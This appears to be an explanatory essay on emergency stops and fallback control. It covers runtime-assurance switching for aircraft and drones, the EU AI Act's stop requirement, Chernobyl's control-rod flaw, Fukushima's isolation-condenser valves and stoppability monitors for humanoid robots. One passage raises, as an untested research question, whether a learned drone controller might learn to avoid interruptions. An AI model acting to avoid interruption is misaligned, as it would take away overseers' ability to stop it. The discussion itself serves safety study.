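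Suppose an aircraft is diving at 200 metres a second, about 720 kilometres an hour. The backup needs one second to level the wings and then pulls up at 5 g, of which 1 g only offsets the aircraft's weight. At constant speed, the aircraft then follows roughly a circle with a radius of

200² ÷ (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,019 metres.

During the first second it loses 200 × sin(angle) metres of height, and during the pull-up 1,019 × (1 − cos(angle)).

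| Dive angle | Height lost in the first second | Height lost in the pull-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 52 m | 35 m | 87 m |
| 30° | 100 m | 137 m | 237 m |
| 45° | 141 m | 299 m | 440 m |
| 60° | 173 m | 510 m | 683 m |

In a 45-degree dive over flat ground, the backup has to take over before the aircraft descends below 440 metres. If the monitor reacts half a second late, the aircraft is at about 370 metres and hits the ground even though the backup works correctly. The crew of Ethiopian 302 faced a similar problem when they cut power to the trim motor after MCAS had moved the stabilizer too far.

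The monitor has to predict what the backup could still do from the aircraft's present position, speed and direction, and add a margin for errors in the sensors and the map. Checking only the height would work badly. A limit of 300 metres would save the aircraft from a 30-degree dive but not from a 45-degree one. A limit of 700 metres would cover all four dives but would also take control from a pilot in safe level flight at 500 metres.

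The backup's own strength sets a similar limit. *Learning When to Act* (2026) uses a backup that pushes harder the further the plant has tilted, until the motors reach their maximum force. If the backup applies 40 newtons per radian of tilt and the motors can produce 10 newtons, it reaches the maximum at

10 ÷ 40 = 0.25 radians, or about 14 degrees.

Beyond that angle, the plant needs more correction than the motors can give, and the proof that the backup works no longer applies. The system therefore predicts the tilt one step ahead and switches at a smaller angle, while the backup still has force in reserve.

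Switching too early also reduces efficiency, because the plant spends more time under the less efficient backup controller. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) describe existing switching designs as overly cautious but still able, in principle, to let the plant become unsafe. They used reinforcement learning to search for better switching rules. In simulations with aircraft models, their method left the experimental controller in control for longer while still guaranteeing safety. Such guarantees depend on the model, so an error in the assumed pull-up or braking strength can make the switch come too late.

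Some systems avoid an abrupt switch by changing the main controller's commands only as much as safety requires. This gives smoother control, but the main controller still has some influence. The approach works better when the main controller makes occasional mistakes than when its output has become worthless.

### Giving control back

After an intervention, the monitor can return control to the main controller as soon as the immediate danger has passed, or keep the backup running until the plant meets stricter conditions. Returning control early can lead to repeated switching, while waiting leaves the plant longer under a backup that may not be able to finish the task.

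A learned controller may also be less reliable just after it resumes control. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied simulated drones that had to avoid other aircraft using incomplete data. The controller was a neural network with a memory, which let it account for aircraft its sensors no longer showed. During an override, the network kept updating this memory while another controller chose the drone's path.

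Conrad and colleagues ran pairs of flights with the same starting conditions, one with an interruption and one without. Interruptions raised the risk of a collision after the network resumed control, so an override could prevent one collision but make a later one more likely. After an interruption, the network's memory held less usable information about the surroundings, which led it to steer differently. That changed what it observed next and disturbed its memory further.

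Their remedy was to tell the network when another controller had replaced its command, and what the command had been. Compared with a standard network that had also trained with interruptions, the best design had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions and 69% fewer mission failures caused by them. It performed no worse in uninterrupted flights. The simulated drones flew at constant speed in a horizontal plane, so the percentages may not carry over to real aircraft.

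This need not conflict with Orseau and Armstrong's aim that a learner behave as though interruptions would never happen again. A controller can use the fact that an override has just occurred without counting the lost reward against the route that led to it. Conrad and colleagues did not test whether the drone would learn to avoid interruptions. During training, interruptions came at random times, so the drone could not prevent them.

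### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Providers must make this possible as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

A requirement that a system can be stopped is easy to meet for software that ranks job applications, because stopping the program leaves nothing in motion. For a controller that runs a physical process, a button that only cuts the program's power may not be enough. The stop procedure may have to include a backup that brings the process to rest or keeps it under control. In *ARC-2*, Eide and Holt (2026) propose separating the withdrawal of a controller's authority from the physical stop. A drone's learned controller could then lose its authority at once while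 a backup flew the drone to a landing site.

Article 14 does not yet apply. The July 2026 law that moves the AI requirements for machines into the Machinery Regulation also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, which were due to start that August. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems in listed areas, including critical infrastructure. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The Act largely leaves aircraft and road vehicles to their own safety laws.

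Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that these dates are fixed and no longer depend on when technical standards are ready. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Regulators may have to decide whether a controller's continued learning after its sale counts as such a change.

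## Reactor shutdowns that did not end the danger: Chernobyl and Fukushima

At Salem, the trip breakers did not open when the protection system signalled them to. At Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, the control rods moved on command, but the reactors were still destroyed. At Chernobyl, the rods briefly strengthened the chain reaction in part of the core. At Fukushima, the rods stopped the chain reaction, but the fuel kept producing heat, and in one reactor a fail-safe circuit signalled a cooling system's valves to close.

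### Reactivity and the graphite displacers

Each nuclear fission releases neutrons, some of which cause further fissions. Reactivity measures how far this chain reaction is from balance. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. A small share of the neutrons, called β, emerges seconds after the fission instead of at once. In a reactor like Chernobyl's, β is roughly half a percent. If reactivity is positive but well below β, growth depends on these late neutrons and is slow enough to control. If reactivity exceeds β, the chain reaction grows even without them, and power can multiply many times within a second.

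Chernobyl's unit 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which graphite slows the neutrons and water boils as it flows up past the fuel in 1,660 vertical tubes. *A simplified analysis of the Chernobyl accident* (Mercier, Yang and colleagues, 2021) explains that because graphite slows the neutrons, the water affects the chain reaction mainly by absorbing them. Reactivity therefore rises when steam or graphite replaces the water.

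Most of the 211 control rods entered the core from above. Nearly every rod had a 4.5-metre graphite displacer hanging below its absorber. When operators withdrew the absorber, the displacer took its place and kept water out, which increased the effect of moving the rod. The core was 7 metres high, so when a rod was fully withdrawn, its displacer sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water at each end.

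When a fully withdrawn rod moved down, its absorber entered the top of the core while its displacer pushed the water out of the bottom. Reactivity fell at the top and rose at the bottom. The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so the displacer took

1.25 ÷ 0.4 ≈ 3.1 seconds

to clear the water below it. Full insertion took 18 seconds.

The rods' overall effect on the core's reactivity in those first seconds depended on where the chain reaction was strongest. Chan and Dastur (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Positive Scram Reactivity to Neutronic Decoupling in the RBMK-1000*, found that inserting the rods added reactivity if there were fewer neutrons in the middle of the core than towards the top and bottom, but reduced it from the start if the middle had the most.

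Mercier and colleagues calculated the effect for a small, repeating section of the core. The first movement of the rods lowered the section's neutron multiplication by 0.34% in normal conditions, but raised it by 0.40% when the upper half contained a lot of xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons. Both figures are probably too high, because the section has two control channels for seven fuel channels, while the real reactor had about one for eight. But even half of 0.40% is a large part of β.

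### How the core reached that state

The operators were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could still power the cooling pumps after a blackout. They planned to run the test at 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat, compared with 3,200 at full power. On 25 April the grid needed the plant's electricity, so the reactor ran at half power for many hours before they could continue. Shortly after midnight, while the operators were switching between automatic power controllers, power dropped to about 30 megawatts for reasons that investigators never established. Xenon builds up after power falls, so the operators had to withdraw more control rods to overcome it, and they could raise the power only to 200 megawatts.

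Chernobyl's rules required a reserve in the core equivalent to at least 15 inserted control rods. Calculations after the accident put the reserve at six to eight. The operators probably did not know this, because the computer that calculated the figure took 10 to 15 minutes and was about 50 metres from their desk. They knew that the reserve helped keep power evenly distributed, but nobody had told them that the emergency stop also depended on it.

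The main source for these events is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers revised their first report and reprinted two Soviet investigations. One of these, by a commission under Nikolai Shteynberg, cites calculations of how an emergency stop would affect the reactor at different reserves.

| Reserve, in equivalent inserted rods | Effect of the emergency stop |
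|---|---|
| About 30 | Strongly reduces reactivity |
| About 15 | Reduces it by less than β in the first six seconds |
| 7 | Increases it for the first eight seconds |

The same rods controlled the reactor in normal operation and stopped it in an emergency, and operators could reassign a rod from one group to the other. Their routine adjustments therefore changed what the emergency stop would do.

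Having many rods did not help either. The Soviet Union told the IAEA in 1986 that the large number of rods made up for their slowness, but nearly all of them had the same design, so when they moved together, their displacers added reactivity at the same time. This was a common-cause failure in which every part worked as designed.

### The last minute

The test began when valves cut off steam to the turbine. Four of the eight main pumps were running on the turbine's remaining energy, and they began to slow down.

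| Time on 26 April | Recorded event |
|---|---|
| 01:23:04 | Turbine valves close |
| 01:23:40 | Operator presses the emergency stop button |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms show power above 530 megawatts and rising too fast |
| 01:23:46 | The four slowing pumps disconnect |
| 01:23:47 | Flow through the other pumps falls by 40%, and steam pressure rises sharply |
| 01:23:49 | An alarm indicates that a fuel tube has burst |

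Bursting tubes raised the pressure around the core, partly detached a heavy plate and jammed the rods. World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* says the rods were then only halfway down. This fits the timing, since at 0.4 metres per second they could have travelled 3.6 metres in nine seconds. Nuclear Engineering International reports that two workers died within hours and that 29 other people died as an immediate result of the accident, nearly all of them from radiation sickness.

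The first IAEA report on Chernobyl, in 1986, said an automatic trip the operators had disabled would have saved the reactor. It would have triggered an emergency stop when the turbine valves closed, 36 seconds before the operator pressed the shutdown button. The 1992 report withdrew this claim. The trip would have sent the same rods into much the same core, and might have destroyed the reactor earlier. Shteynberg's commission thought any emergency stop from about 00:30 would probably have damaged the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this.

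### Whether the stop started the runaway

The rise in power has two explanations. In the first, the slowing pumps let the water boil near the bottom of the core, steam spread up the tubes and reactivity rose, and the rods then worsened a runaway that had already begun. In the second, the reactor was stable until the rods moved, and their displacers started the runaway.

Shteynberg's commission argued for the second. The records show no increase in power between the time the turbine valves closed and the time the operator pressed the button. Water flow fell by only 10 to 15% in that time, and both Soviet and American calculations showed that the extra steam added very little reactivity. The commission could not establish why the operator pressed the button, but found nothing in the readings that required it. The Kurchatov Institute, which had overseen the reactor's scientific development,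 compared 13 possible causes with the recorded data, and only the displacers were consistent with it.

The other Soviet investigation, by a working group under Armen Abagyan, left the question open. In all three computer models, the chain reaction shifted to the bottom of the core after the rods began to move. But power rose from 200 megawatts to a peak of 700, 1,800 or 16,000, which is 3.5, 9 or 80 times the initial level. None of the models reproduced the alarms that came three seconds after the button was pressed, so something besides the rods may have contributed, such as the pumps failing to move nearly boiling water.

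However, the mismatch is weak evidence for another cause because the results were so sensitive to starting conditions. In one set of calculations that Shteynberg's commission cites, a 20% uncertainty in the initial power distribution changed the number of fuel assemblies that reached the point of destruction from 5 to 40. Three or four would have been enough to wreck the reactor. The pumps' designers also concluded that the pumps had kept working. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, objected in Nuclear Engineering International that the IAEA's experts had revived a discredited theory about the pumps.

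Mercier and colleagues still name the pumps as a possible trigger. They describe four of them stopping suddenly, but in the records those pumps slowed gradually and disconnected three seconds after the first power alarms. They also write that the operators pressed the button because they saw power rising, but Shteynberg's commission did not find this in the data.

The IAEA's advisers did not settle what started the accident, but they called the insertion of the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor". The evidence in their report points to the stop command as the more likely trigger, with steam then causing most of the damage. They thought it hardly mattered whether the rods had triggered the accident, because the flaw could have caused it either way. That is a reasonable view for anyone designing an emergency stop. In both accounts, the stop added reactivity to a reactor that was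 already unstable.

### Changes to the remaining RBMKs

Engineers had measured the displacer effect in 1983, while starting up the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and Chernobyl's unit 4. They proposed longer absorbers and a limit on how many rods operators could withdraw completely. The chief designer told the other plants that changes would follow, but none did. Many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

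The quickest remedy after the accident was to reset the rods' upper limit so that they always stayed about 1.2 metres inside the core. The displacers then reached almost to the bottom and had little water to push out. The IAEA lists the later changes, as Soviet officials reported them:

- New rods have longer absorbers and leave no column of water at the bottom of the core.
- Full insertion takes 12 seconds instead of 18.
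- A separate fast system inserts 24 further rods in less than 2.5 seconds.
- Extra fixed absorbers and more highly enriched fuel make reactivity less sensitive to steam.
- The control room displays the rod reserve, which is now 43 to 48 rods, and steady operation below 700 megawatts is no longer allowed.

Before the accident, losing all the cooling water could add 4 to 5 β of reactivity in a core with well-used fuel. The 24 fast rods remove a little over 2 β, so they could not have offset this alone. The fixed absorbers cut the increase to about 1 β, which the fast rods can offset.

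*The Characteristics of the RBMK Core* (Afanasieva, Burlakov et al., 1993) concludes that the changes rule out another accident of the Chernobyl type. Burlakov worked at the Kurchatov Institute, so this was not an outside review, but the conclusion follows if the reported measurements are right. The IAEA's advisers warned that if plants used the richer fuel to keep fuel in the core for longer, the sensitivity to steam would increase again.

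### Heat after a successful shutdown

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake shook the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and units 1 to 3 shut down automatically. Control rods stopped the chain reaction in each reactor. But fission leaves unstable fragments that continue to decay and release heat, and control rods can't stop that decay.

The heat from a single burst of fission falls roughly in proportion to t^−1.2, where t is the time since the burst. Adding up the bursts over the whole period of operation gives a common approximation:

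P ÷ P₀ = 0.066 × (t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2)

P is the decay heat, P₀ the power before shutdown, t the time since shutdown and T the time the reactor had been running, both in seconds. Take a reactor that has run for a year at 3,000 megawatts of heat. A year is about 31.6 million seconds, so an hour after shutdown the heat is

3,000 × 0.066 × (3,600^−0.2 − 31,600,000^−0.2) ≈ 3,000 × 0.066 × (0.194 − 0.032) ≈ 32 megawatts.

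| Time after shutdown | Decay heat | Share of full power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 81 MW | 2.7% |
| 1 hour | 32 MW | 1.1% |
| 1 day | 14 MW | 0.5% |
| 1 week | 8 MW | 0.3% |
| 30 days | 4 MW | 0.1% |

Heating a kilogram of water from 20°C and boiling it away takes about 2.6 megajoules. A day after shutdown, the reactor's 14 megawatts of heat can therefore still boil off about 5.4 kilograms a second (14 ÷ 2.6), or nearly 20 tonnes an hour. If nobody replaces that water, the fuel eventually becomes uncovered and melts.

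The earthquake had cut the plant's connection to the grid, but diesel generators started and powered the cooling systems. About 50 minutes later, the tsunami flooded the generators and many of the electrical panels. The *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* by TEPCO, the plant's owner, describes how units 1 to 3 then lost their core cooling functions one after another as direct current (DC) power failed.

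### The isolation condenser at unit 1

Unit 1 had two isolation condensers, A and B, which could cool the reactor without pumps. In an isolation condenser, steam from the reactor rises into tubes that run through a tank of water and condenses there, and the condensed water flows back to the reactor by gravity. The American Nuclear Society says the tanks in such a system hold enough water for about eight hours, after which someone has to refill them.

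Each condenser had four motor-driven valves. Valves 1 and 4 were inside the containment, the pressure-tight structure around the reactor, and valves 2 and 3 were outside it. If a pipe broke outside, radioactive steam could escape, so a detection circuit would signal the valves to close. The circuit ran on DC power, and its designers made it fail-safe, so losing that power also triggered the signal to close.

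That rule makes sense if a broken pipe is the main danger. During a blackout it is harmful, because the pumps have stopped and a condenser that works without pumps is especially valuable. The circuit could not distinguish the two situations, and on 11 March the pipes were intact as far as investigators could tell. The undervoltage coils at Salem worked on the same principle, but there the response to a loss of power was the right one, because dropping the rods is nearly always safe.

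The motors also needed power to close the valves, so the final positions depended on the order in which the flood cut the circuits. A valve could close only if the detection circuit failed before its motor lost power. Otherwise it would stay where it was.

### What investigators found about the valves

Both condensers had started automatically at 14:52, six minutes after the earthquake. The operators stopped them 11 minutes later and then used only condenser A, turning it on and off to control the pressure. TEPCO said the operators were keeping the reactor from cooling faster than 55°C an hour. Several operators told the parliamentary inquiry that they had been checking for a leak because pressure was falling fast.

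After the tsunami, operators in the control room could not monitor the condensers. *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, by the government's Investigation Committee, explains that the control room's water level and pressure readings depended on a 24-volt DC supply. Some pressure gauges inside the reactor building worked without electricity, but someone had to go there to read them.

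When some DC power returned that evening, indicator lamps showed that valves 2A and 3A were closed. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the operators opened them at 18:18 and steam appeared, which showed that condenser A could still remove some heat. They closed valve 3A seven minutes later.

The official inquiries disagreed about the valves inside the containment. The government's committee thought that valves 1A and 4A had closed most of the way, leaving too little flow to cool the reactor properly. This could have happened only if the alternating current (AC) driving the valves outlasted the detection circuit's DC supply. The parliamentary inquiry said that no sequence of failures could produce this, and rejected the fail-safe closure as the reason for condenser A's poor response.

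Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority re-examined the question in its *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014). It found that such a sequence was possible and consistent with the flooding of the electrical equipment, but would be hard to confirm because nobody knows exactly when each panel failed. It concluded that valves 2A and 2B had closed and that 1B and 4B had stayed open, but it could not determine the positions of 1A and 4A.

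The water tanks are indirect evidence. An inspection in October 2011 found tank B at its normal level of about 80%, consistent with its condenser having stayed off. Tank A was at 65% and had no leak, so TEPCO concluded that valves 1A and 4A had not closed completely. Tank A had lost about 19% of its normal contents (15 ÷ 80), some of which may have boiled off before the tsunami. Condenser A therefore did much less cooling than its water supply allowed. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that the valves were almost completely closed and that the system did not work after the power failed.

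The fail-safe signal was probably only one of the reasons condenser A was off. The operators had been controlling it with valve 3A, which they had probably closed shortly before the tsunami. If so, the condenser would have stayed off until someone reopened that valve, even without the signal. But because valve 2A had also closed, reopening 3A alone would not have been enough, and nothing in the control room showed this until the lamps came back on.

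### What passive cooling changes

Passive cooling removes heat through gravity, evaporation and natural circulation instead of pumps. Unit 1's condensers already worked this way, so the newer designs differ mainly in their valves and water supply. In Westinghouse's AP1000, for example, the valves to the emergency heat exchanger open when they lose control power or air pressure. The heat exchanger is inside the containment, so a broken pipe would not release steam directly outdoors. This largely removes the conflict at unit 1, where the safe valve position for a broken pipe was the wrong one for a blackout.

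The AP1000's designers aim for three days of cooling without AC power or operator action. In the example of the 3,000-megawatt reactor, decay heat would boil off about 280 tonnes of water in the first eight hours and 1,400 tonnes in three days. Cooling for nine times as long takes only five times as much water because the decay heat keeps falling.

But the fuel produces as much heat as before, and eventually someone has to replace the water or remove the heat another way. In a system that recycles its water inside the containment, the heat still has to reach the outside air.

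Passive systems also depend on valves. A valve that opens when power fails can open when it isn't needed and cool the reactor too quickly. TEPCO gave this rapid cooling as the reason the operators at unit 1 turned the condensers off. Operators who can close the valve to prevent this can also leave it closed by mistake. The forces that drive natural circulation are weak, and gas that does not condense, such as hydrogen from overheated fuel, can collect in the tubes and block the flow. Operators therefore need instruments that work in a blackout and show whether heat is leaving the reactor.

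## Walking robots that fall when power is cut

Like the reactors at Fukushima, a two-legged robot can still be dangerous after a successful shutdown, because it can fall on someone once its motors lose power. Its emergency stop therefore has to keep it under automatic control until it stands still or sits down.

### Why a power cut becomes a fall

A robot standing on two legs stays up only while its centre of mass is above the area under and between its feet. Walking takes the centre of mass outside that area again and again, and the next foot has to land in time to catch it. A simple pendulum model gives the distance ahead of the centre of mass at which the foot must land for the robot to come to rest:

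d = v × √(h ÷ g)

Here v is the walking speed, h the height of the centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report by an IEEE study group, put the average humanoid robot at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. If its centre of mass is 0.85 metres above the floor and it walks at 1 metre a second, then

d = 1 × √(0.85 ÷ 9.81) ≈ 0.29 metres.

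A foot might reach only 0.15 metres ahead of the ankle, so the robot has to take another step to stop, which it can't do without power. Brakes on the joints don't help, because they also prevent the step. A fixed arm is normally safe with its joints braked and its power off, but Prather and Keller warn that engineers must assume a humanoid locked in the same way is unstable.

If the centre of mass of a 66-kilogram robot drops by 0.75 metres, the fall releases 66 × 9.81 × 0.75 ≈ 490 joules, about as much as a 5-kilogram weight dropped from 10 metres. A rigid rod as tall as the robot, tipping from a lean of 5 degrees, would hit the floor after about 1.2 seconds, with its top moving at 7 metres a second. A real robot's knees would probably fold, which would change both figures. A robot 20% taller with the same proportions falls with about twice the energy (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1), because it is heavier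 and falls further.

According to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, manufacturers know of no one seriously injured or killed by a humanoid robot, though some models now weigh nearly 200 pounds (91 kilograms). This is weak evidence of safety, because many of the robots have worked apart from people. Agility Robotics' Digit robots have operated for a total of more than 65,000 hours, but every model before the newest had to work behind barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

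### A stop that keeps the motors running

A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, which leaves a walking robot unable to catch itself. Nathan Bivans, whose company FORT Robotics sells safety controllers, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. The robot therefore needs a fallback controller. When someone presses the stop button, this program takes over, placing the feet and moving the arms to keep the robot balanced.

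In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), Sun, Pan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens investigated when such a stop succeeds. They used a fallback controller that brings the robot to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state for when it cannot continue. In this case, the robot stands upright with both feet on the ground and its arms in a default posture.

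The robot still needs power to hold that stance, so the completed stop resembles category 2, which the electrical standard for machines does not allow as an emergency stop. The robot can be switched off completely only after someone supports it or it moves into a position it can hold without power.

### How likely a stop is to succeed

Sun and colleagues define stoppability as the probability that the fallback controller, triggered in the robot's present state, reaches the stable stance within a time limit without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint moving past its limit on the way. In symbols:

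V(x) = Pr(x_T ∈ X_terminal for some T ≤ T_max, and x_t ∈ X_safe for all t from 0 to T | x₀ = x)

The state x describes the robot at the moment of the stop, including its position and joint angles. X_terminal is the set of acceptable final stances, X_safe is the set of states without a fall or other violation, and T_max is the time limit. The result is a probability because friction, contact forces and disturbances vary.

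Designers then choose a threshold α and call a state stoppable if V(x) is at least α. If 93 of 100 stops from the same state would succeed, the state is stoppable at a threshold of 0.9 but not at 0.95. Whether a state is stoppable also depends on the fallback controller, so improving that controller can make more states stoppable.

Nobody can calculate V exactly for a machine with dozens of joints and changing contact with the ground. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a neural network, called a monitor, to estimate it while the robot works. The monitor can warn that a stop would probably fail, or trigger the stop itself when the estimate falls below α, before the robot reaches a state from which it cannot stop safely. As in automatic ground-collision avoidance, the threshold must leave enough margin for the takeover to work.

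### Training the monitor on simulated stops

Engineers have to carry out the whole stop to find out whether a state is stoppable. On a real robot, each failure could damage the hardware, and they generally can't return the robot to mid-stride to try again. In a simulator, they can start from any recorded state. Sun and colleagues ran the fallback controller from many such states and labelled each one 1 if the robot reached the final stance safely and 0 otherwise.

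Each state was tested with only one stop, so its label is a single success or failure. The network can still learn a probability from many similar states. If eight of ten similar states have the label 1, the training error is smallest when the network's output for them is 0.8.

Most states add little to the training. During steady walking, for example, nearly every simulated stop succeeds, so more labels from that phase would hardly change the network. The network makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between stoppable and unstoppable states. Sun and colleagues therefore trained it in rounds. After each round, they identified the kinds of states it classified least accurately, then sampled new runs densely where those states occurred and sparsely elsewhere.

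After 17 rounds, the monitor trained with the targeted method recognized 87.9% of unstoppable states, using 7,339 labelled states from 54 simulated runs. A monitor trained on 12,564 evenly spaced labelled states, also from 54 runs, recognized 89.2%. The targeted method thus needed about 42% fewer simulated stops but was slightly less accurate. Sun and colleagues also report a gain over even sampling with a similar number of labels, but the evenly sampled labels came from only 30 runs, so the targeted method's greater variety of runs may explain some of the gain.

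### Results on the Unitree G1

The robot was a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 powered joints. It had to pick up an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another area and put it down. For the test on real movements, the researchers used five runs that were not in the monitor's training data. The monitor correctly classified 94.1% of the unstoppable states and 70.0% of the stoppable ones.

Sun and colleagues recorded the robot's movements, replayed them in the simulator, and used the simulated outcome of a stop from each state as the correct answer for this test. The robot did not perform the stops itself, so the 94.1% measures how well the monitor agrees with the simulator on realistic movements, not how often the G1 would survive a real emergency stop.

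In the simulations, most failed stops were collisions rather than falls. The robot's legs stood still, but its upper body hit something as the arms moved to their final posture. The fallback controller had no information about the surroundings, so it could swing an arm into the conveyor. The monitor's risk estimates were highest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object.

Failed stops were also common in simulations by Sun and colleagues. About 28% of the evenly sampled states were unstoppable, meaning that an emergency stop would have caused a collision or a fall. The researchers nevertheless describe failed stops as inherently rare in normal operation. A fallback controller that first drew the arms back from the conveyor might prevent many of these failures. The researchers suggest a recovery step that brings the robot to a stoppable state before the stop begins.

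Higher floor friction reduced the monitor's accuracy the most. One version recognized 88.8% of unstoppable states with the default settings, but only 74.7% when the simulated friction was higher. Sun and colleagues explain that on a normal floor the feet slip slightly as the robot brakes, which absorbs some of its momentum. If the feet grip too well, that momentum tips the robot over the edges of its feet. The monitor's training data included few falls of this kind. Changing the joints' damping and motor settings made almost no difference to accuracy.

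Designers can make the monitor more cautious by changing the threshold. The table gives simulated results for four settings.

| Threshold setting | Unstoppable states recognized | Stoppable states recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Fairly strict | 96.5% | 88.3% |
| Fairly loose | 89.1% | 96.8% |
| Loosest | 81.5% | 98.9% |

Moving from the fairly strict setting to the strictest reduces missed unstoppable states from 3.5% to 0.6%, but raises false alarms from 12% to 38% of stoppable states. If every alarm stopped the robot, it would hardly get any work done. The false alarm rate on the five real runs was 30%, also too high for a monitor that stops the robot by itself. Sun and colleagues have not yet connected the monitor to the switching logic, so nobody knows how often a working robot would stop.

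### Does 99% meet safety integrity level 2?

Sun and colleagues claim that recognizing more than 99% of unstoppable states satisfies the requirements of safety integrity level (SIL) 2, the second lowest of the four levels in IEC 61508. The 99% matches one SIL 2 target, which requires a function that acts no more than once a year to fail on less than 1% of demands.

A monitor on a working robot acts far more often than that. For functions in frequent or continuous use, SIL 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Suppose the robot enters an unstoppable state once an hour and the monitor misses 0.62% of these states, its miss rate at the strictest setting. The monitor would then miss 0.0062 states an hour, which is 6,200 times the limit. A miss is harmless if nobody needs to stop the robot at that moment, but even if only one miss in a thousand led to a dangerous failure,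 the rate would be about six times the limit. The calculation is rough, because the monitor might miss one state and recognize the next a fraction of a second later.

Prather and Keller explain that besides a failure rate, each SIL also requires measures against systematic faults, such as mistakes in the specification or the software, which depend on how the developers worked. For the most critical safety functions of industrial robots, ISO 10218 requires SIL 2 with a hardware fault tolerance of one, so the function must still work after any single hardware fault. Sun and colleagues' accuracy test of a neural network does not cover what happens if the computer running it fails. The 99.4% also comes entirely from simulation, and the friction test showed how much accuracy can drop when conditions change.

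Prather and Keller doubt that failure rates per hour are a suitable measure for balance. A humanoid can fall with every part working if someone pushes it hard enough or the floor is too slippery. They propose measuring how often the robot succeeds at specific tasks under specific disturbances, and point to ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard that covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. When they wrote, no standards body had published a test method for humanoids.

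### When the fault also disables the fallback controller

People often press an emergency stop because the robot has a fault, and that fault may also affect the fallback controller. If the task software has frozen, a fallback program on the same computer may not start. If the robot's tilt sensor is wrong by 10 degrees, the fallback controller will try to balance at the wrong angle. If the battery fails, no program can drive the motors.

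Designers can add a second computer, a second tilt sensor and a backup battery. Each handles some faults, but the spares can fail too. They also depend on the same legs, so a jammed knee can still make the robot fall, however many controllers it has.

In a category 1 stop, a timer cuts the motor torque, so a humanoid would fall if its fallback controller needed a moment longer to regain balance. Without a timer, a faulty controller could keep the robot moving after someone had pressed the stop button. Designers have to decide in advance how long a robot moving under power remains less dangerous than a falling one.

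The last layer of protection therefore has to work without a controller, either by making the fall less harmful or by keeping people out of reach. Neura Robotics, a German company, takes the first approach with its 176-pound (80-kilogram) humanoid. In an article carried by Mint, its founder says that if a joint stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This should keep the robot from toppling full length onto someone a metre away, but it could still hurt a person within reach of the collapsing body. If the motors have to fold the legs in the right order, the collapse needs power and a working controller.

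Prather and Keller mention soft contact surfaces, airbags and overhead gantries that hold the robot up in hazardous areas. They also discuss having the robot fall away from people. That requires knowing where everyone is, and there may be no safe direction if people are on both sides.

### Sitting down, separate computers and fall zones

According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Agility's new robot, Digit 5, moves aside or stands still when it detects someone at a distance, and can fold its legs and sit if the person comes very close. Sitting lowers its centre of mass. If the robot can stay seated without power, its motors can then be turned off, which would make this a true category 1 stop, unlike a stop that ends in a powered stance. But the robot needs time and working legs to sit down, so this helps more when a person approaches than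 when a part suddenly fails. Agility is still assembling the evidence that the robot is safe.

Digit 5's system for detecting people runs on a safety computer from NVIDIA. A separate safety computer can take over when the main one freezes, but it has to share as little as possible with the main computer, for the same reason that a reactor's trip system has its own sensors and logic. An NVIDIA director says that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to exchange information often, and that the company's software lets them run together. The exchange may help the safety system choose a better response than a sudden stop. It also means a fault in one system can affect the other, and the failure of a shared chip or power supply could disable both.

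Keeping people farther away than the robot can fall protects them even if all of its electronics fail. As an example, Prather and Keller describe a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, extended in the direction of travel. Digit 5 is 1.80 metres tall, so its zone would cover

π × 1.80² ≈ 10 square metres.

The robot can also reach up to 2.2 metres, so if it fell with its arms raised, it could hit someone outside that circle. A fall zone with a 2.2-metre radius would cover about 15 square metres. An Agility executive quoted in Claims Journal complained that customers cannot put a 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure around each of 150 robots. If those dimensions are in feet, each enclosure would cover about 19 square metres, so the fall zone would save little space. However, the zone moves with the robot, so people can use the floor once the robot has passed.

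The robot also has to react before anyone enters the zone. Suppose it walks at 1 metre a second and needs one second to come to a stable stance, braking evenly over 0.5 metres, while a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres a second. It must start to stop when the person is

1.8 + 0.5 + 1.6 = 3.9 metres

away. The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps about 3 metres away from walking robots, according to *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots*. Bivans proposes calculating the zone continuously from the robot's speed, the height of its centre of gravity and the floor's friction. The last of these is hard for a robot to know before it steps on the floor, and it was also the condition that most reduced the accuracy of Sun and colleagues' monitor.
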